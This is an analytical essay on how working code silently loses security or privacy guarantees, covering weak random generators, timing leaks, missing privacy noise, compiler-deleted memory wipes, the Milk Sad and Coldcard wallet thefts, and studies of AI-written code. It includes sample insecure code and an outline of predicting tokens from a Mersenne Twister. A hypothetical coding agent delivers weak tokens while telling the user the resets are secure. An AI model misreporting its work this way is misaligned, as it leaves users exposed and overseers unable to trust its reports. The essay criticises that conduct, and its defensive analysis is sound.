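# Code substitutions that silently remove security or privacy guarantees

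## What a security or privacy guarantee is, and why working code can lack it

Software that handles passwords, keys or personal data has to produce the right outputs and limit what an outsider can learn or do. Many methods produce the right outputs equally well, but only some of them also limit outsiders. A number from a fast general-purpose random generator looks just like a number from a secure one, so a programmer who picks the fast generator can end up with a program that works and passes its tests but has lost its protection. The loss is silent if nobody tells the people who rely on that protection about the substitution.

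Human programmers made such substitutions long before language models wrote code. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) wrote in *Security in the Real World* that bad random numbers were probably the most serious problem in products that use cryptography. His example was the Netscape Navigator browser, whose weak random number generator produced keys so poor that the quality of the encryption no longer mattered.

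Language models now write much of the code people use. A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, is a language model that writes code on request, for example from a description in ordinary English. A coding agent also runs commands and edits files by itself, so it can run a project's tests, read the errors and try again until the tests pass. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* that these models learned from large collections of open-source code, which include both secure and insecure practices, and that the standard benchmarks mainly measure whether the code passes unit tests. Passing tests is weak evidence that code protects security or privacy, as even a very small program can show.

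### A password-reset service in three functions

Take a web service with user accounts. Someone who has forgotten a password asks for a reset, and the service emails a link that contains a token, a long random string. Whoever presents the token may set a new password. Once a week the service also publishes how many people used it, and it adds a little random noise so that the figure does not give away whether any particular person was among them. In Python the core of the service could look like this:

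```python
def issue_token():
    return secrets.token_urlsafe(32)

def check_token(submitted, stored):
    return secrets.compare_digest(submitted, stored)

def weekly_count(active_users):
    return round(len(active_users) + laplace_noise(scale=1 / EPSILON))
```

The documentation of Python's *secrets* module lists password resets among the uses of its token functions. The argument 32 sets the number of random bytes, which gives 256 bits of entropy, so a guesser would need on the order of 2 to the power 256 attempts. The function `compare_digest` checks whether two strings are equal using a "constant-time compare", which reduces the risk that the time taken reveals something about the stored token. In the last function, `laplace_noise` stands for a helper that draws a random number centred on zero. `EPSILON` is the privacy parameter, and a smaller value produces larger noise. At 0.5, the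 noise shifts the published figure by about two users on average.

Now change one line in each function.

```python
def issue_token():
    return "".join(random.choices(URL_SAFE, k=43))

def check_token(submitted, stored):
    return submitted == stored

def weekly_count(active_users):
    return len(active_users)
```

`URL_SAFE` holds the same 64 characters that the original tokens use, and 43 is their length. A reviewer in a hurry might take some of these changes for tidying up, because nearly all Python code compares strings with `==` and the weekly figure is now exact.

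All three protections are gone. Python's maintainers designed the `random` module for modelling and simulation, and an attacker who has seen enough of its output can compute the next values. The `==` comparison can stop at the first wrong character, so its running time leaks information about the stored token. The exact count lets a reader who already knows about every other user work out whether the remaining user was active that week.

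A developer might test that each of the service's tokens consists of 43 permitted characters and that ten thousand calls give ten thousand different tokens. They might also test that `check_token` returns true for the right token and false for the same token with one character altered, and that `weekly_count` returns a number within 20 of 1,000 when there are 1,000 active users.

The altered version passes every test, and does so slightly more reliably than the original. Laplace noise has no upper limit, so with `EPSILON` at 0.5 the noisy count falls outside the 20-user margin about once in 28,000 runs, while the exact count never does. A developer who investigated that rare failure and deleted the noise to stop it would see the test suite become more reliable. An agent that works until the tests pass can stop at either version.

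### Guarantees, adversaries and functional tests

The tests above are all functional tests, which check that given inputs produce the expected outputs. A guarantee is a stated limit on what an adversary can learn or do, and it holds for every run of the program, including runs nobody tested. The adversary is the person or program the guarantee is meant to stop, and is assumed to have stated knowledge and powers.

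A guarantee includes assumptions about what the adversary knows and can do, and these differ between the three functions. The adversary of `issue_token` can request resets for their own account, read as many of those tokens as they like, and wants the token for somebody else's account. The adversary of `check_token` can submit guesses and time the replies. The adversary of `weekly_count` is usually assumed to be stronger, since they read the published figure and may already know who all the other users were. The word "secure" has no definite meaning unless the adversary is specified. For example, `compare_digest` helps against someone who times the replies but not against someone who can read the database that stores the tokens.

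According to Schneier, you can watch an encryption product encrypt and decrypt a file, know that it works, and still "have no idea if it's secure or not". He thought a month of testing by a thousand beta testers would not change that. He also distinguished security from safety engineering, which has to cope with random faults, whereas an adversary repeatedly makes exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong moment. Tests on typical inputs are reasonable evidence about random faults, but poor evidence about someone who looks for the exceptional case.

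Siddiq and colleagues make the same distinction for AI-written code, between functional correctness, which concerns intended input–output behaviour, and security correctness, which concerns properties such as confidentiality under adversarial conditions. A functional failure shows up as a failed test or a crash, while a vulnerability may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. In their experiments, a program counts as secure if it passes all its functional tests and none of a set of exploit tests succeeds. This is a sensible measure, but it is weaker than a guarantee because it covers only the attacks that someone thought to test.

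### Properties of sets of runs

A functional test can catch the loss of some security protections. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls the record of a single run of a program a trace. Some security rules apply to each trace separately, such as "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file" and access control, which requires every operation to fall within the rights of whoever requested it. One bad run is enough to show a violation, so an ordinary test can catch it. Schneier's remark that security has nothing to do with functionality is therefore too sweeping.

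Other rules cannot take this form. Suppose a company promises that its mean response time over all runs will stay below one second. Whether a single three-second response breaks the promise depends on all the other responses. Clarkson and Schneider call a property that a whole set of runs has or lacks a hyperproperty. Let T be the set of all runs that a program can produce. A rule about single runs is a set P of allowed runs, and the program obeys it when T ⊆ P, that is, when each run is in P. A hyperproperty is a set H of allowed *sets* of runs, and the program obeys it when T ∈ H, that is, when the whole set of its runs is one of the allowed sets.

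A program holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing arbitrarily among the three. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If a code substitution makes the program always output the secret bit, an observer can read the secret from the output. Checking any single output against the old specification finds nothing wrong, because both 0 and 1 were already permitted.

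Programmers routinely narrow specifications like this, starting with a loose description and settling the open choices step by step until a computer can run the result. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing behaviours can never break a rule about single runs but can break a hyperproperty.

The same is true of the altered reset service. With 1,000 active users, the noisy `weekly_count` could also have returned exactly 1,000. Each string that `random.choices` produces is valid on its own, with 43 permitted characters. These changes remove guarantees about how the outputs relate to each other and to the data behind them. In `check_token`, both versions return the same values and differ only in running time, which the functional tests do not record.

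To find a leak, then, someone has to compare runs. Pasqua, Ceccato and Tonella (2024), in *Hypertesting of Programs*, work through a few lines of code with a secret variable, `key`, and a public one, `log`. If `log` starts at 6, a run with `key` at 0 ends with `log` at 5, and a run with `key` at 1 ends with `log` at 0. (The paper prints 1 for that last value, but its code sets `log` to 0.) Neither result is wrong by itself, but comparing them reveals the leak, because only the secret input changed and the public output changed with it. The choice of runs also matters. The code assigns `log` in four places, which makes sixteen pairs, and Pasqua and colleagues find only four worth checking.

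Clarkson and Schneider prove the general result behind this method. If violations of a hyperproperty always show up in at most k runs, it can be checked with an ordinary single-run check on k copies of the program running side by side. So these guarantees can be tested, but not with the usual kind of test.

The comparison takes more work when outputs are random or running times fluctuate, because two runs will differ anyway and the claim is about how often each outcome occurs. Under the timing requirement in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026), two runs that start with different secret keys should have approximately the same probability of finishing within a given number of steps. The paper's tool found that GabFeed, a chat server, violates this requirement, as an earlier tool had also found.

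The noisy count's guarantee, differential privacy, is of the same statistical type. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes it as requiring that the distribution of outputs stay statistically indistinguishable between any two datasets that differ in one individual's data. *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduced a formal language for probabilistic hyperproperties that can express differential privacy, among other requirements. A single published count of 1,002 doesn't show whether the guarantee holds, because the true count may have been 1,000 or 1,001, or it may have been 1,002 with no noise added. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends automated statistical tests that try to refute the privacy claim, and warns that such tests may have to run the code millions of times.

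For the reset token, the guarantee must also assume a limit on the adversary's computing power. Even secure software generators stretch a short random seed into a long stream of numbers, so someone with unlimited time could try every seed. The guarantee is that no *feasible* computation predicts the next token. No number of random-looking sample tokens can establish that.

Clarkson and Schneider report that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty rather than a rule about single runs. They do not prove that this holds for all such policies, because researchers have no agreed formal definition of an information-flow policy.

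### The catalogue of known weaknesses

Security engineers share a list of the mistakes that cause losses like these, called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). It is a numbered public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses and 1,477 entries in total, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). An entry describes a type of mistake and typically gives its consequences, examples of bad code and cases from real products.

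The change to `issue_token` falls under MITRE's *CWE-338*, the use of a cryptographically weak random number generator in a security context. Real cases include a PHP web framework that made tokens with an ordinary generator and a library for encrypted connections whose generator could produce only 65,536 different keys. The change to `check_token` falls under *CWE-208*, observable timing discrepancy. One case is a Java framework that compared message signatures with Java's ordinary string comparison.

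Researchers and toolmakers use CWE numbers as shared labels. One benchmark that Siddiq and colleagues used has 100 tasks spanning 45 CWE categories, and CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, tags a check for weak random numbers with CWE-338.

Readers cannot tell from the label alone whether a given line is a mistake, because that depends on what the value is for. `random.choices` is a good way to simulate rolls of a die, and CWE-338 applies only "in a security context". GitHub's *Insecure randomness*, the help page for the CodeQL check, suggests as a rule of thumb that a value is security-sensitive if predicting it would let an attacker do something they otherwise could not. A reset token qualifies, since anyone who can predict it can take over the account.

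## When a change of method counts as a silent loss of the guarantee

Besides the purpose of the code, it matters whether the new method really is weaker, whether any check exposed it and whether anyone mentioned it. Let G stand for the guarantee at issue, such as the unpredictability of a reset token. A change of method is a silent loss of G when five conditions hold:

1. The task needs G, because someone asked for it or because the evident use of the code requires it.
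2. The requested method, or the customary one for such a task, supplies G.
3. The delivered code behaves as that method would on every check anyone made.
4. The delivered code lacks G against the relevant adversary.
5. Nobody told the person who relies on G.

A user can need G without asking for it. Someone who asks for a password-reset page needs tokens that strangers cannot guess, whether or not they use the word "secure". An agent that sets up a database may make up a password nobody asked for, and that password still has to be hard to guess.

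Sometimes the request itself is incompatible with the guarantee. If a client insists on `random.choices` for reset tokens, the tokens will be weak because of the client's choice. Similarly, no method could publish an exact weekly count with differential privacy. An assistant should object to either request, but following it would not be a substitution.

Whether a loss is silent depends on which checks people ran. If the team had timed `check_token` on many thousands of guesses, they might have caught the switch to `==`, in which case the loss would not have been silent. The same line of code can therefore cause a silent loss in one project but not in another. This is odd for a definition but hard to avoid, since silence depends on what people know about the code.

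Many changes of method do no harm. Thirty-two bytes read directly from the operating system's secure generator are as hard to guess as the output of `secrets.token_urlsafe(32)`. Comparing with `==` is harmless in an offline script whose running time no attacker can measure.

If the change is disclosed, the loss is no longer silent, but the guarantee is still gone. A manager who is told that the weekly figure is now exact, and can reveal whether a given person was active, can accept or reject the change. "The person who relies on G" means whoever decides to run the code or publish its results believing that G holds. The service's users also rely on G, but they seldom see any notice and have to trust whoever makes that decision.

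The altered reset service lost its guarantees through exchange in `issue_token` and `check_token`, and through omission in `weekly_count`. Exchanges can be much subtler, such as training a model on shuffled batches when the privacy calculation assumes randomly sampled ones. A third form, miscalibration, uses the right method with a wrong setting. For example, someone might type `scale=EPSILON` in `weekly_count` where the formula needs `1 / EPSILON`. With `EPSILON` at 0.5, the noise is four times too small and the real ε is 2. One person's presence can then change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to 7.4, when the promised limit was 1.65. Because the code still adds noise and the published figure still varies, a reviewer would have to redo the arithmetic to notice the problem.

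### The deleted memory wipe

Compilers gave programmers a well-documented case of silent loss about twenty years before coding assistants came into use. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and its optimiser rewrites the program to run faster. Programs in C often overwrite a password or key after using it, so that anyone who later reads that memory, through some other bug or from a crash dump, finds only zeros:

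```c
void log_in(void) {
    char password[64];
    read_password(password, sizeof password);
    check_password(password);
    memset(password, 0, sizeof password);
}
```

The `memset` call fills the 64 bytes with zeros. The function then ends, and no correct program can read `password` again. The optimiser therefore treats the call as a "dead store", a write whose value nothing reads, and deletes it. The program still gives the same output for every input, but the password stays in memory until something else overwrites it.

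Wagner (2002), in *Optimizer Removes Code Necessary for Security*, reported this as a serious bug to the developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler. Florian Weimer (signing as fw, 2002) closed the report within a week, writing that it was not a bug because the wipe has no externally visible effect under the C language specification. Howard (2002), in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work*, warned programmers about the same behaviour on behalf of Microsoft's security team and said the optimisation was common in most modern C and C++ compilers.

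The five conditions all hold here. Zeroing a password just before discarding it has an obvious purpose, and the wipe would have achieved it. Without the wipe, the machine code still passes every possible functional test, but it does not protect the password from an adversary who can read leftover memory. Compilers do not normally report that they have deleted the wipe. Ma, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *We just did not have that on the embedded system*, found the same problem in a student competition to build secure devices. All 47 submissions they studied had passed the organisers' functional tests, but the compiler had removed 5 of 10 `memset` calls in one submission and 11 of 30 in another. Interviewed participants who had wiped memory with the standard function did not know that the compiler could remove the call.

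D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) named this problem in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. The gap arises when an optimisation is formally proved correct and the compiler implements it without error, but it still removes a guarantee that the source code provided. They trace this to the idealised machine used in correctness proofs, where a function's local variables cease to exist once the function returns, while on a real machine their bytes stay in memory.

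Their paper also defines "the same behaviour" relative to an observer. Two programs are equivalent for an observer if each can produce every sequence of observations that the other can. In one example, the first program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, and the second sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. Both finish with y at 6, so an observer who sees only y cannot tell them apart, but one who also sees the final x can. A functional test is like the observer who sees only y, while an adversary who reads leftover memory is like the one who also sees x.

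Wipes are only one example. Code motion, an optimisation that reorders instructions, can make a program load a secret before checking that it has the right privileges, if that order is usually faster. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (Tsoupidi, Troubitsyna and Papadimitratos, 2024) points out that compilers can also turn constant-time code back into code whose running time depends on a secret.

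Deng and Namjoshi (2018), in *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, compare the difficulty of checking each deletion for safety with that of checking it for correctness. They call a change correct if the program's outputs stay the same for every input, and secure if it also creates no new leak. A leak consists of two different secret inputs, a and b, and a public input, c, such that runs on (a, c) and (b, c) differ in their outputs or in the public values they leave behind. Leakage therefore depends on pairs of runs, whereas correctness depends on single runs, a difference much like the one Clarkson and Schneider draw.

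A program can quickly check that the removal of dead stores was correct, but Deng and Namjoshi prove that no program can determine in every case whether the removal was secure. They take any program Y and add two lines at the end. The first copies a secret into a public variable, and the second sets that variable to zero. Deleting the second line creates a leak only if Y eventually finishes, and no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program finishes. Tools can still settle many real cases.

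The problem continued after it was publicized. In *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017) examined eleven security projects with a compiler they had modified to report deleted writes. They found 51 deleted wipes, 32 of them on data they judged sensitive. Only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL had an effective wiping function and used it consistently.

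Defences against the optimiser can also fail. In the Linux kernel's random-number code, developers replaced a vulnerable `memset` with a specially protected function. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers then had to repair that function twice, once for the GCC compiler and once for the Clang compiler.

*Binsec/Rel* (2022) tests 17 ways to wipe a secret from memory under ten compiler versions. At the two highest optimisation levels tested, every compiler version deleted the plain loop and the plain `memset`. A trick from OpenSSL, which Yang and colleagues had rated effective in practice, kept the wipe in the program, but GCC had saved another copy of the secret elsewhere in memory, and nothing erased that copy. Checking that the wipe survives compilation therefore does not show that the secret is gone.

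### Cases near the boundary

A helper function that calls `Math.random()`, JavaScript's ordinary random number generator, is a good way to scatter snowflakes in an animation. The snowflakes' positions don't need to be unpredictable, so no guarantee is missing. If a colleague later uses the same function to name private download links, which must be hard to guess, that reuse causes the loss, and whoever wrote the animation did nothing wrong.

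A repeatable test of `weekly_count` needs a fixed seed, which makes the generator produce the same sequence every time. If the seeded generator reaches production, anyone with the source code can recompute the noise and subtract it from the published figure. The guarantee is then lost from the day of release, no matter who let the setting through. The loss is silent because the noise still has the right size and spread, so even a statistical test of its distribution could pass.

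The conditions have to be checked again whenever someone new starts to rely on the code. Suppose a developer asks for a quick demo with invented users, and the assistant leaves the noise out of the weekly count. No guarantee is lost at this point, because the demo contains no real person's data. Six months later, the company opens the demo to customers without changing the code. The guarantee is now needed, and if nobody mentions the missing noise, the launch counts as a silent loss. Whether the author is to blame is a separate question, which depends on what they could have known when they wrote the code. An assistant that saw a deployment script for real customers has a weaker excuse than one that saw only the word "demo".

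Then there is the fallback, which programmers often add with good intentions:

```python
try:
    from secrets import token_urlsafe
except ImportError:
    token_urlsafe = weak_token  # uses random.choices
```

If the secure module fails to load, the fallback keeps the service running with predictable tokens. Every test passes on the developer's machine because the module loads there and every token is secure. A guarantee covers every run, so this code lacks it wherever the module could fail to load, even if it never has. Without the fallback, the service would stop with an error, which is inconvenient but hard to miss. A logged warning discloses the change only if the operator reads it.

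### Three objections

The GCC dispute produced a strong version of the objection that nobody asked for security. Wagner had quoted a GCC statement that a compiler has a bug if its output does not "correctly" execute the source code. Weimer (2002) replied that "correctly" meant according to the C standard and GCC's documentation, not just "as expected". Toolmakers cannot satisfy expectations that nobody wrote down, and switching off optimisation to be safe made programs take roughly three times as long to run in tests by Xu and colleagues. D'Silva and colleagues likewise decline to call optimisers buggy for violating criteria they were not designed to meet.

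Programs zero memory to prepare it for ordinary use as well as for security, so Wagner goes too far in suggesting that the compiler presume a security purpose and keep any `memset` that writes zeros. The objection is strong for compilers, which follow a published standard, and it holds wherever the purpose is unclear. A request for "a random string", with no context, does not call for a secure generator. But a coding assistant works from requests in ordinary language, where no official standard defines what is left unsaid, and a request such as "Write a password-reset page" makes the purpose clear enough.

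One could also accept all of this and say that a silent loss is only an ordinary bug. Software has always had faults that tests miss, and a deleted wipe is a fairly mild one. None of the faults that Yang and colleagues reported received a CVE, an entry in the public register of specific vulnerabilities, because an attacker would need a separate flaw to exploit them. Some of the contestants whom Ma and colleagues interviewed doubted that wiping was worth much, since an attacker who could read the memory could probably do worse.

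A deleted memory wipe does harm only if a separate flaw exposes the memory, whereas an attacker can exploit a predictable reset token without a second flaw. That difference affects severity, but both are silent losses, because the term doesn't describe how much damage will follow. The separate flaw does sometimes occur. Yang and colleagues report that in January 2016 OpenSSH fixed a vulnerability that let a malicious server read users' private keys through a combination of leaking memory and faulty wipes. Sourceware's *Erasing Sensitive Data*, a chapter of the GNU C library's manual, now calls the deletion of wipes "inappropriate" because erasure is a precaution against bugs.

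More functional testing improves the chance of catching an ordinary bug, but no amount of it would expose the altered `check_token`.

The last objection concerns disclosure. Suppose an agent builds the reset service with `random.choices`, adds the comment "replace in production", and tells the user that secure password resets now work. There is a good case for the comment, since it sits next to the problem and stays with the code after the conversation ends, and anyone who deploys software ought to read the code first. For a maintainer who reviews every line, a clear comment may well be better than a warning buried in a long summary.

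Many users will read only the summary, though, because a summary is largely meant to spare them the code. Written warnings can fail to reach people, as happened with memory wipes deleted by compilers. SEI, a software engineering institute, explains the problem with an example in its C coding guidance. Yet only half of the 62 programmers surveyed by Xu and colleagues knew about this class of compiler-introduced bug, despite averaging seven years' experience with C.

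This comment is also too vague. "Replace in production" could refer to speed or style, and a reader would not learn that strangers can predict the tokens. The summary also falsely describes the resets as secure. A notice counts as disclosure only if it names the missing guarantee and reaches the person who would rely on that guarantee before they do, and one sentence in the summary would have been enough for that.

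## Ordinary random numbers used where secret ones are needed

In the altered reset service, a stranger can work out someone else's token because `random.choices` uses an ordinary random number generator. Ordinary and secure generators share the same basic design. Each keeps a block of memory, its state, and applies two fixed formulas to it. One produces the next output, xₙ = g(sₙ), and the other produces the next state, sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ). A starting value, the seed, determines the first state. The formulas are public, so anyone who learns the state at any point can compute every later output.

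The designers of an ordinary generator choose the formulas for speed and for an even spread of values. The designers of a secure generator also have to make sure that the outputs don't help anyone predict the rest. Cryptographers make this exact with the next-bit test, which Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali introduced in the early 1980s. Take a generator that stretches a secret seed of k random bits into a longer string b₁b₂…bₘ. An algorithm A sees the first i bits and has to guess the next one. The generator passes if, for every position i and every efficient algorithm A,

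Pr[A(b₁…bᵢ) = bᵢ₊₁] ≤ 1/2 + μ(k).

"Efficient" means that A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The allowance μ(k) shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every constant c. So no feasible computation does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

Nobody can run this test, because it covers every efficient algorithm, including those that nobody has thought of. Nobody has proved that any generator passes it either, and such a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which is an open problem. People trust the secure generators that operating systems supply because many cryptographers have tried and failed to break them. A single algorithm is enough to show that a generator fails, and such algorithms are public for the ordinary generators in common use.

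### Recovering the state from the outputs

Python's `random` module uses the Mersenne Twister, whose state consists of 624 numbers of 32 bits each. To produce an output, it takes the next number from the state and scrambles its bits in four steps. These steps are reversible, so a full 32-bit output reveals one of the 624 numbers. When the generator has used all 624, it computes a new set, building each number from three older ones. An observer who has seen 624 consecutive outputs can therefore recover the whole state and run the published algorithm to predict every later output.

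The tokens from `random.choices` reveal less than that, but still enough to recover the generator's state. To pick one of 64 characters, Python draws two 32-bit outputs, and the character depends only on the first six bits of the first output. A 43-character token therefore reveals 258 bits. The Mersenne Twister combines bits only by exclusive or (addition without carrying), so each revealed bit gives one linear equation in the 19,937 unknown bits of the state. Seventy-eight tokens give 20,124 equations, but some may be redundant, so an attacker would collect a few more tokens before solving the system by computer.

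To attack the reset service, the attacker requests 80 or 90 resets for their own account, reads the tokens in the emails and solves for the generator's state. They then request a reset for the victim's account, compute the token that the service has just sent to the victim, and set a new password. On a busy site, other users' requests fall in between, and the attacker has to guess how many. A service that runs several processes, each with its own generator, is even harder to attack. These complications make the attack harder, but they don't guarantee that it will fail.

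JavaScript's `Math.random()` becomes predictable after far fewer outputs. Chrome and the server platform Node.js share a JavaScript engine, V8, which since 2015 has used the xorshift128+ generator, with only 128 bits of state. Each call reveals about 52 bits, so three consecutive outputs contain more bits than the state does. A common JavaScript idiom for a quick random string, `Math.random().toString(36).slice(2)`, prints nearly all of the output. An attacker who collects a handful of these strings can compute the ones that follow.

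### Seeds that are too small

An attacker need not recover the state at all if there are few enough seeds to try. The next-bit test assumes a seed that is secret, random and long, and programmers often supply one that falls short. This version of `issue_token` takes its seed from the clock:

```python
def issue_token():
    rng = random.Random(time.time_ns() % 2**32)
    return f"{rng.getrandbits(128):032x}"
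```

The function can return at most 2³² = 4,294,967,296 different tokens, because its seed is a 32-bit number and the same seed always gives the same token. The token therefore has at most 32 bits of entropy, even though its 32 hexadecimal digits could represent 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) values. A computer generating a million candidates per second can list every possible token in about 72 minutes, and the complete list fits on a 128-gigabyte memory stick.

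A website can slow down anyone who submits billions of guesses, but an attacker who knows to the millisecond when the service issued the token has only a million candidates to try. If the programmer had used the time in whole seconds, which is common, the attacker would have two or three, because the server's reply normally includes the time.

A test that draws ten thousand tokens in a row would find no duplicates, because the clock advances between calls. In real use, the service issues tokens at scattered times, and after about 77,000 of them there is a 50% chance that two are identical.

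Switching to a secure generator but keeping the 32-bit seed would not help, because the attacker could run that generator on every possible seed. Python's `random` takes a long seed from the operating system unless the programmer sets one, so the original `random.choices` token is vulnerable to state recovery but not to a search through seeds.

### The "Milk Sad" thefts

On 21 July 2023 the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet found it empty. Anyone who knows a wallet's secret key can spend the money in it. This owner had generated the key on a laptop with no network connection and kept it in hardware devices made for storing keys. A friend who took similar precautions had also lost everything. The two had created their wallets several years apart, yet the thief had emptied both in the same minute on 12 July. The security firm Distrust's *Technical write-up* describes how a group of friends and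 specialists found the cause.

Both victims had used Libbitcoin Explorer, a free command-line tool. Its command `bx seed -b 256` was supposed to produce 256 bits of entropy, which a second command turned into a phrase of 24 words. The investigators read the source code and found that `bx seed` filled those 256 bits with output from a Mersenne Twister seeded with 32 bits of the system clock. To confirm this, they ran the official release twice with the clock fixed at zero. Both runs printed the same 24 words, beginning "milk sad wage cup", and the flaw was named "Milk Sad" after the first two.

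The thief only had to generate the wallet for each possible seed, derive its address and look for that address on Bitcoin's public ledger of transactions. The thefts did not involve state recovery, because each wallet came from a fresh generator and its owner kept the output secret. No website limited the number of guesses. According to Distrust's *Milk Sad Disclosure*, a decent gaming PC with well-optimised software could search all 4.3 billion seeds in less than a day, although a real attack would take a few days because of the tool's various key lengths and formats. Asking for a longer key did not help. NVD's *CVE-2023-39910 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, gives the entropy as 32 bits "regardless of settings".

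The main theft took about 29.65 bitcoins, worth more than $850,000 at the August 2023 exchange rate. Distrust puts the total above $900,000 when other currencies and some smaller transfers are included, but says some of the emptied wallets may have had a different flaw.

The number of victims is harder to establish. The investigators first found more than 2,600 weak wallets that had been used, but over 2,550 of them formed an unusual cluster with tiny deposits from October 2018. Distrust's *Update #13* (2025) raised the cluster's count to more than 227,200 wallets. Their creator had drawn many keys in sequence from one generator, which Libbitcoin Explorer doesn't do, so the wallets probably came from another program with the same weakness. Outside the cluster, the first search found fewer than 50 wallets that looked like those of ordinary users, but that search was incomplete.

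The flaw arose from a substitution of the kind described in the previous section. The maintainers switched the command to the Mersenne Twister in October 2016 and released the change in March 2017. *Mastering Bitcoin* still described the command as using the operating system's random number generator, a description that project members had supplied. (The investigators suspect that some earlier versions were weak too, so the description may not have been safe to rely on even before the change.) The command also rejected requests for fewer than 128 bits because a shorter seed would be unsafe, but it checked only the seed's length, not its entropy.

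When the investigators reported the problem, the maintainers replied that it was not a bug, because the documentation already marked the command as unsuitable for real wallets. One wiki page had a warning that pseudorandom seeding "can introduce cryptographic weakness into your keys". But several other documentation pages showed the command in recipes for making wallets without a warning, and the book had no warning either. The investigators have the stronger argument, because a reader couldn't learn from the wiki's warning that strangers can compute the key, and someone who followed the book would never have seen that page.

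Other wallets failed in similar ways. Trust Wallet's browser extension also used a Mersenne Twister with a 32-bit seed, and its users lost about $170,000. The seed came from a proper source of randomness instead of the clock, but this made little difference because an attacker can try every 32-bit seed. Cake Wallet had a helper function that used an ordinary generator by default and a secure one only on request, and the code that created wallets used the default.

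A much larger loss came to light in July 2026. Coldcard, a pocket device for storing Bitcoin keys, has a hardware random number generator for creating them. Its maker, Coinkite, found that a 2021 code change had unintentionally switched key generation to a software generator seeded from predictable values specific to each device. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reports that keys from the Mk3 model had roughly 40 bits of entropy instead of 128. If one gaming PC can search 32 bits in a day, 256 of them can search 40 bits in a day. Several developers reproduced the attack almost at once with the help of frontier AI models.

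*Coldcard RNG Flaw Linked to Suspected $88.6M Bitcoin Theft* (Jungco, 2026) reported suspected thefts from 4,585 addresses by early August. According to *Coldcard's $112 Million Bitcoin Flaw Hid for Five Years* (Faisal, 2026), the suspected thefts totaled more than $112 million by late November, and at least 15 independent security reviews had missed the flaw. Routine tests did not detect it because the device still contained its secure generator and the recovery phrases still looked valid.

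### Why statistical tests of randomness do not help

Inspecting the output more closely would not have protected Libbitcoin users. The security firm Zellic prints a 192-bit sample of the flawed command's output, which begins d9151079 and contains 88 ones. A fair coin tossed 192 times gives 96 heads on average, and the count often differs from that by seven or more, so 88 is not unusual.

Statistical test suites check whether a generator's output looks random, for instance by measuring the lengths of runs of equal bits and the correlation between nearby numbers. The Mersenne Twister passes most standard tests and fails only a few that detect its particular kind of linear structure. These tests examine only the generator's output, whereas an adversary knows the algorithm and may know something about the seed. Suppose a program encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on using a strong cipher with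 a key of all zeros. No standard test can distinguish the result from coin tosses, yet anyone who guesses the key can reproduce all of it.

Failing a statistical test is good evidence against a generator, but passing is very weak evidence that an adversary can't predict it. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator passes the next-bit test exactly when it passes every efficient statistical test, but a test suite contains only a limited list of them. The suites don't, for example, try all 2³² clock seeds to see whether any of them produces the string in question. That test would almost certainly have exposed the Libbitcoin output, but only someone who already suspected the generator and the size of the seed would think to run it. The investigators' experiment with the frozen clock worked because it compared two runs.

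### How often AI-written code makes this mistake

Human programmers made the changes to Libbitcoin Explorer and Coldcard before coding assistants were in general use. For AI-written code, the available figures range from about half a percent to roughly 40 percent. Some of the variation comes from differences between models, but most of the studies measure different things.

The lowest figure comes from *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which examined code that ChatGPT wrote in real conversations with users between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers ran a scanner over the code in 3,032 conversations that involved generating random numbers, then reviewed the flagged samples by hand. In 17 cases, the code used a weak generator where it needed a secure one. That is 0.56% of the conversations (the paper prints 0.47%). The same study's figure for weak hash functions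 and ciphers was much higher, at about 20%.

Most random-number code, such as code for dice rolls in a game, has nothing to protect, though. The failure rate among programs that needed unpredictable numbers would be more useful, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not count those programs. If they made up one conversation in twenty, the 17 cases would be about 11% of them. The rate also seems to vary widely by language. Only 2 of the 2,810 Python snippets with random-number code were cases, compared with 15 of the 150 Java snippets, or one in ten. Python is popular for simulation and data analysis, which may explain part of the gap.

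The figure of 17 is also likely to be too low. The scanner had six rules for random numbers: three for Python and one each for Java, JavaScript and C#. Such rules match patterns in the text of the code. They can find a familiar call next to a variable named `password`, but a helper function that returns "an ID" gives them nothing to match, even if another file emails that ID as a reset token. Reviewing the flagged samples by hand removes false alarms and can't bring back the cases that the rules missed. The scan found no weak case in 352 JavaScript snippets, which may reflect well on ChatGPT or may only show the limits of a single rule. (What scanners can and can't detect is a matter for a later section.)

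An older study appears to show the opposite, but both studies' figures could be true of the same body of code. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined code in public projects that developers had produced with GitHub Copilot and similar tools. Insufficiently random values were the most frequent weakness, at 18.15% of the 628 found, or about 114. All 628 came from 200 snippets that had at least one weakness, so the percentage shows how common this weakness was among the weaknesses in flawed code, not how much random-number code is unsafe. A tool that flags every call to an ordinary generator will also count some harmless uses, such as dice rolls, as weaknesses. The study concerns early versions of these assistants, so its result is best treated as historical.

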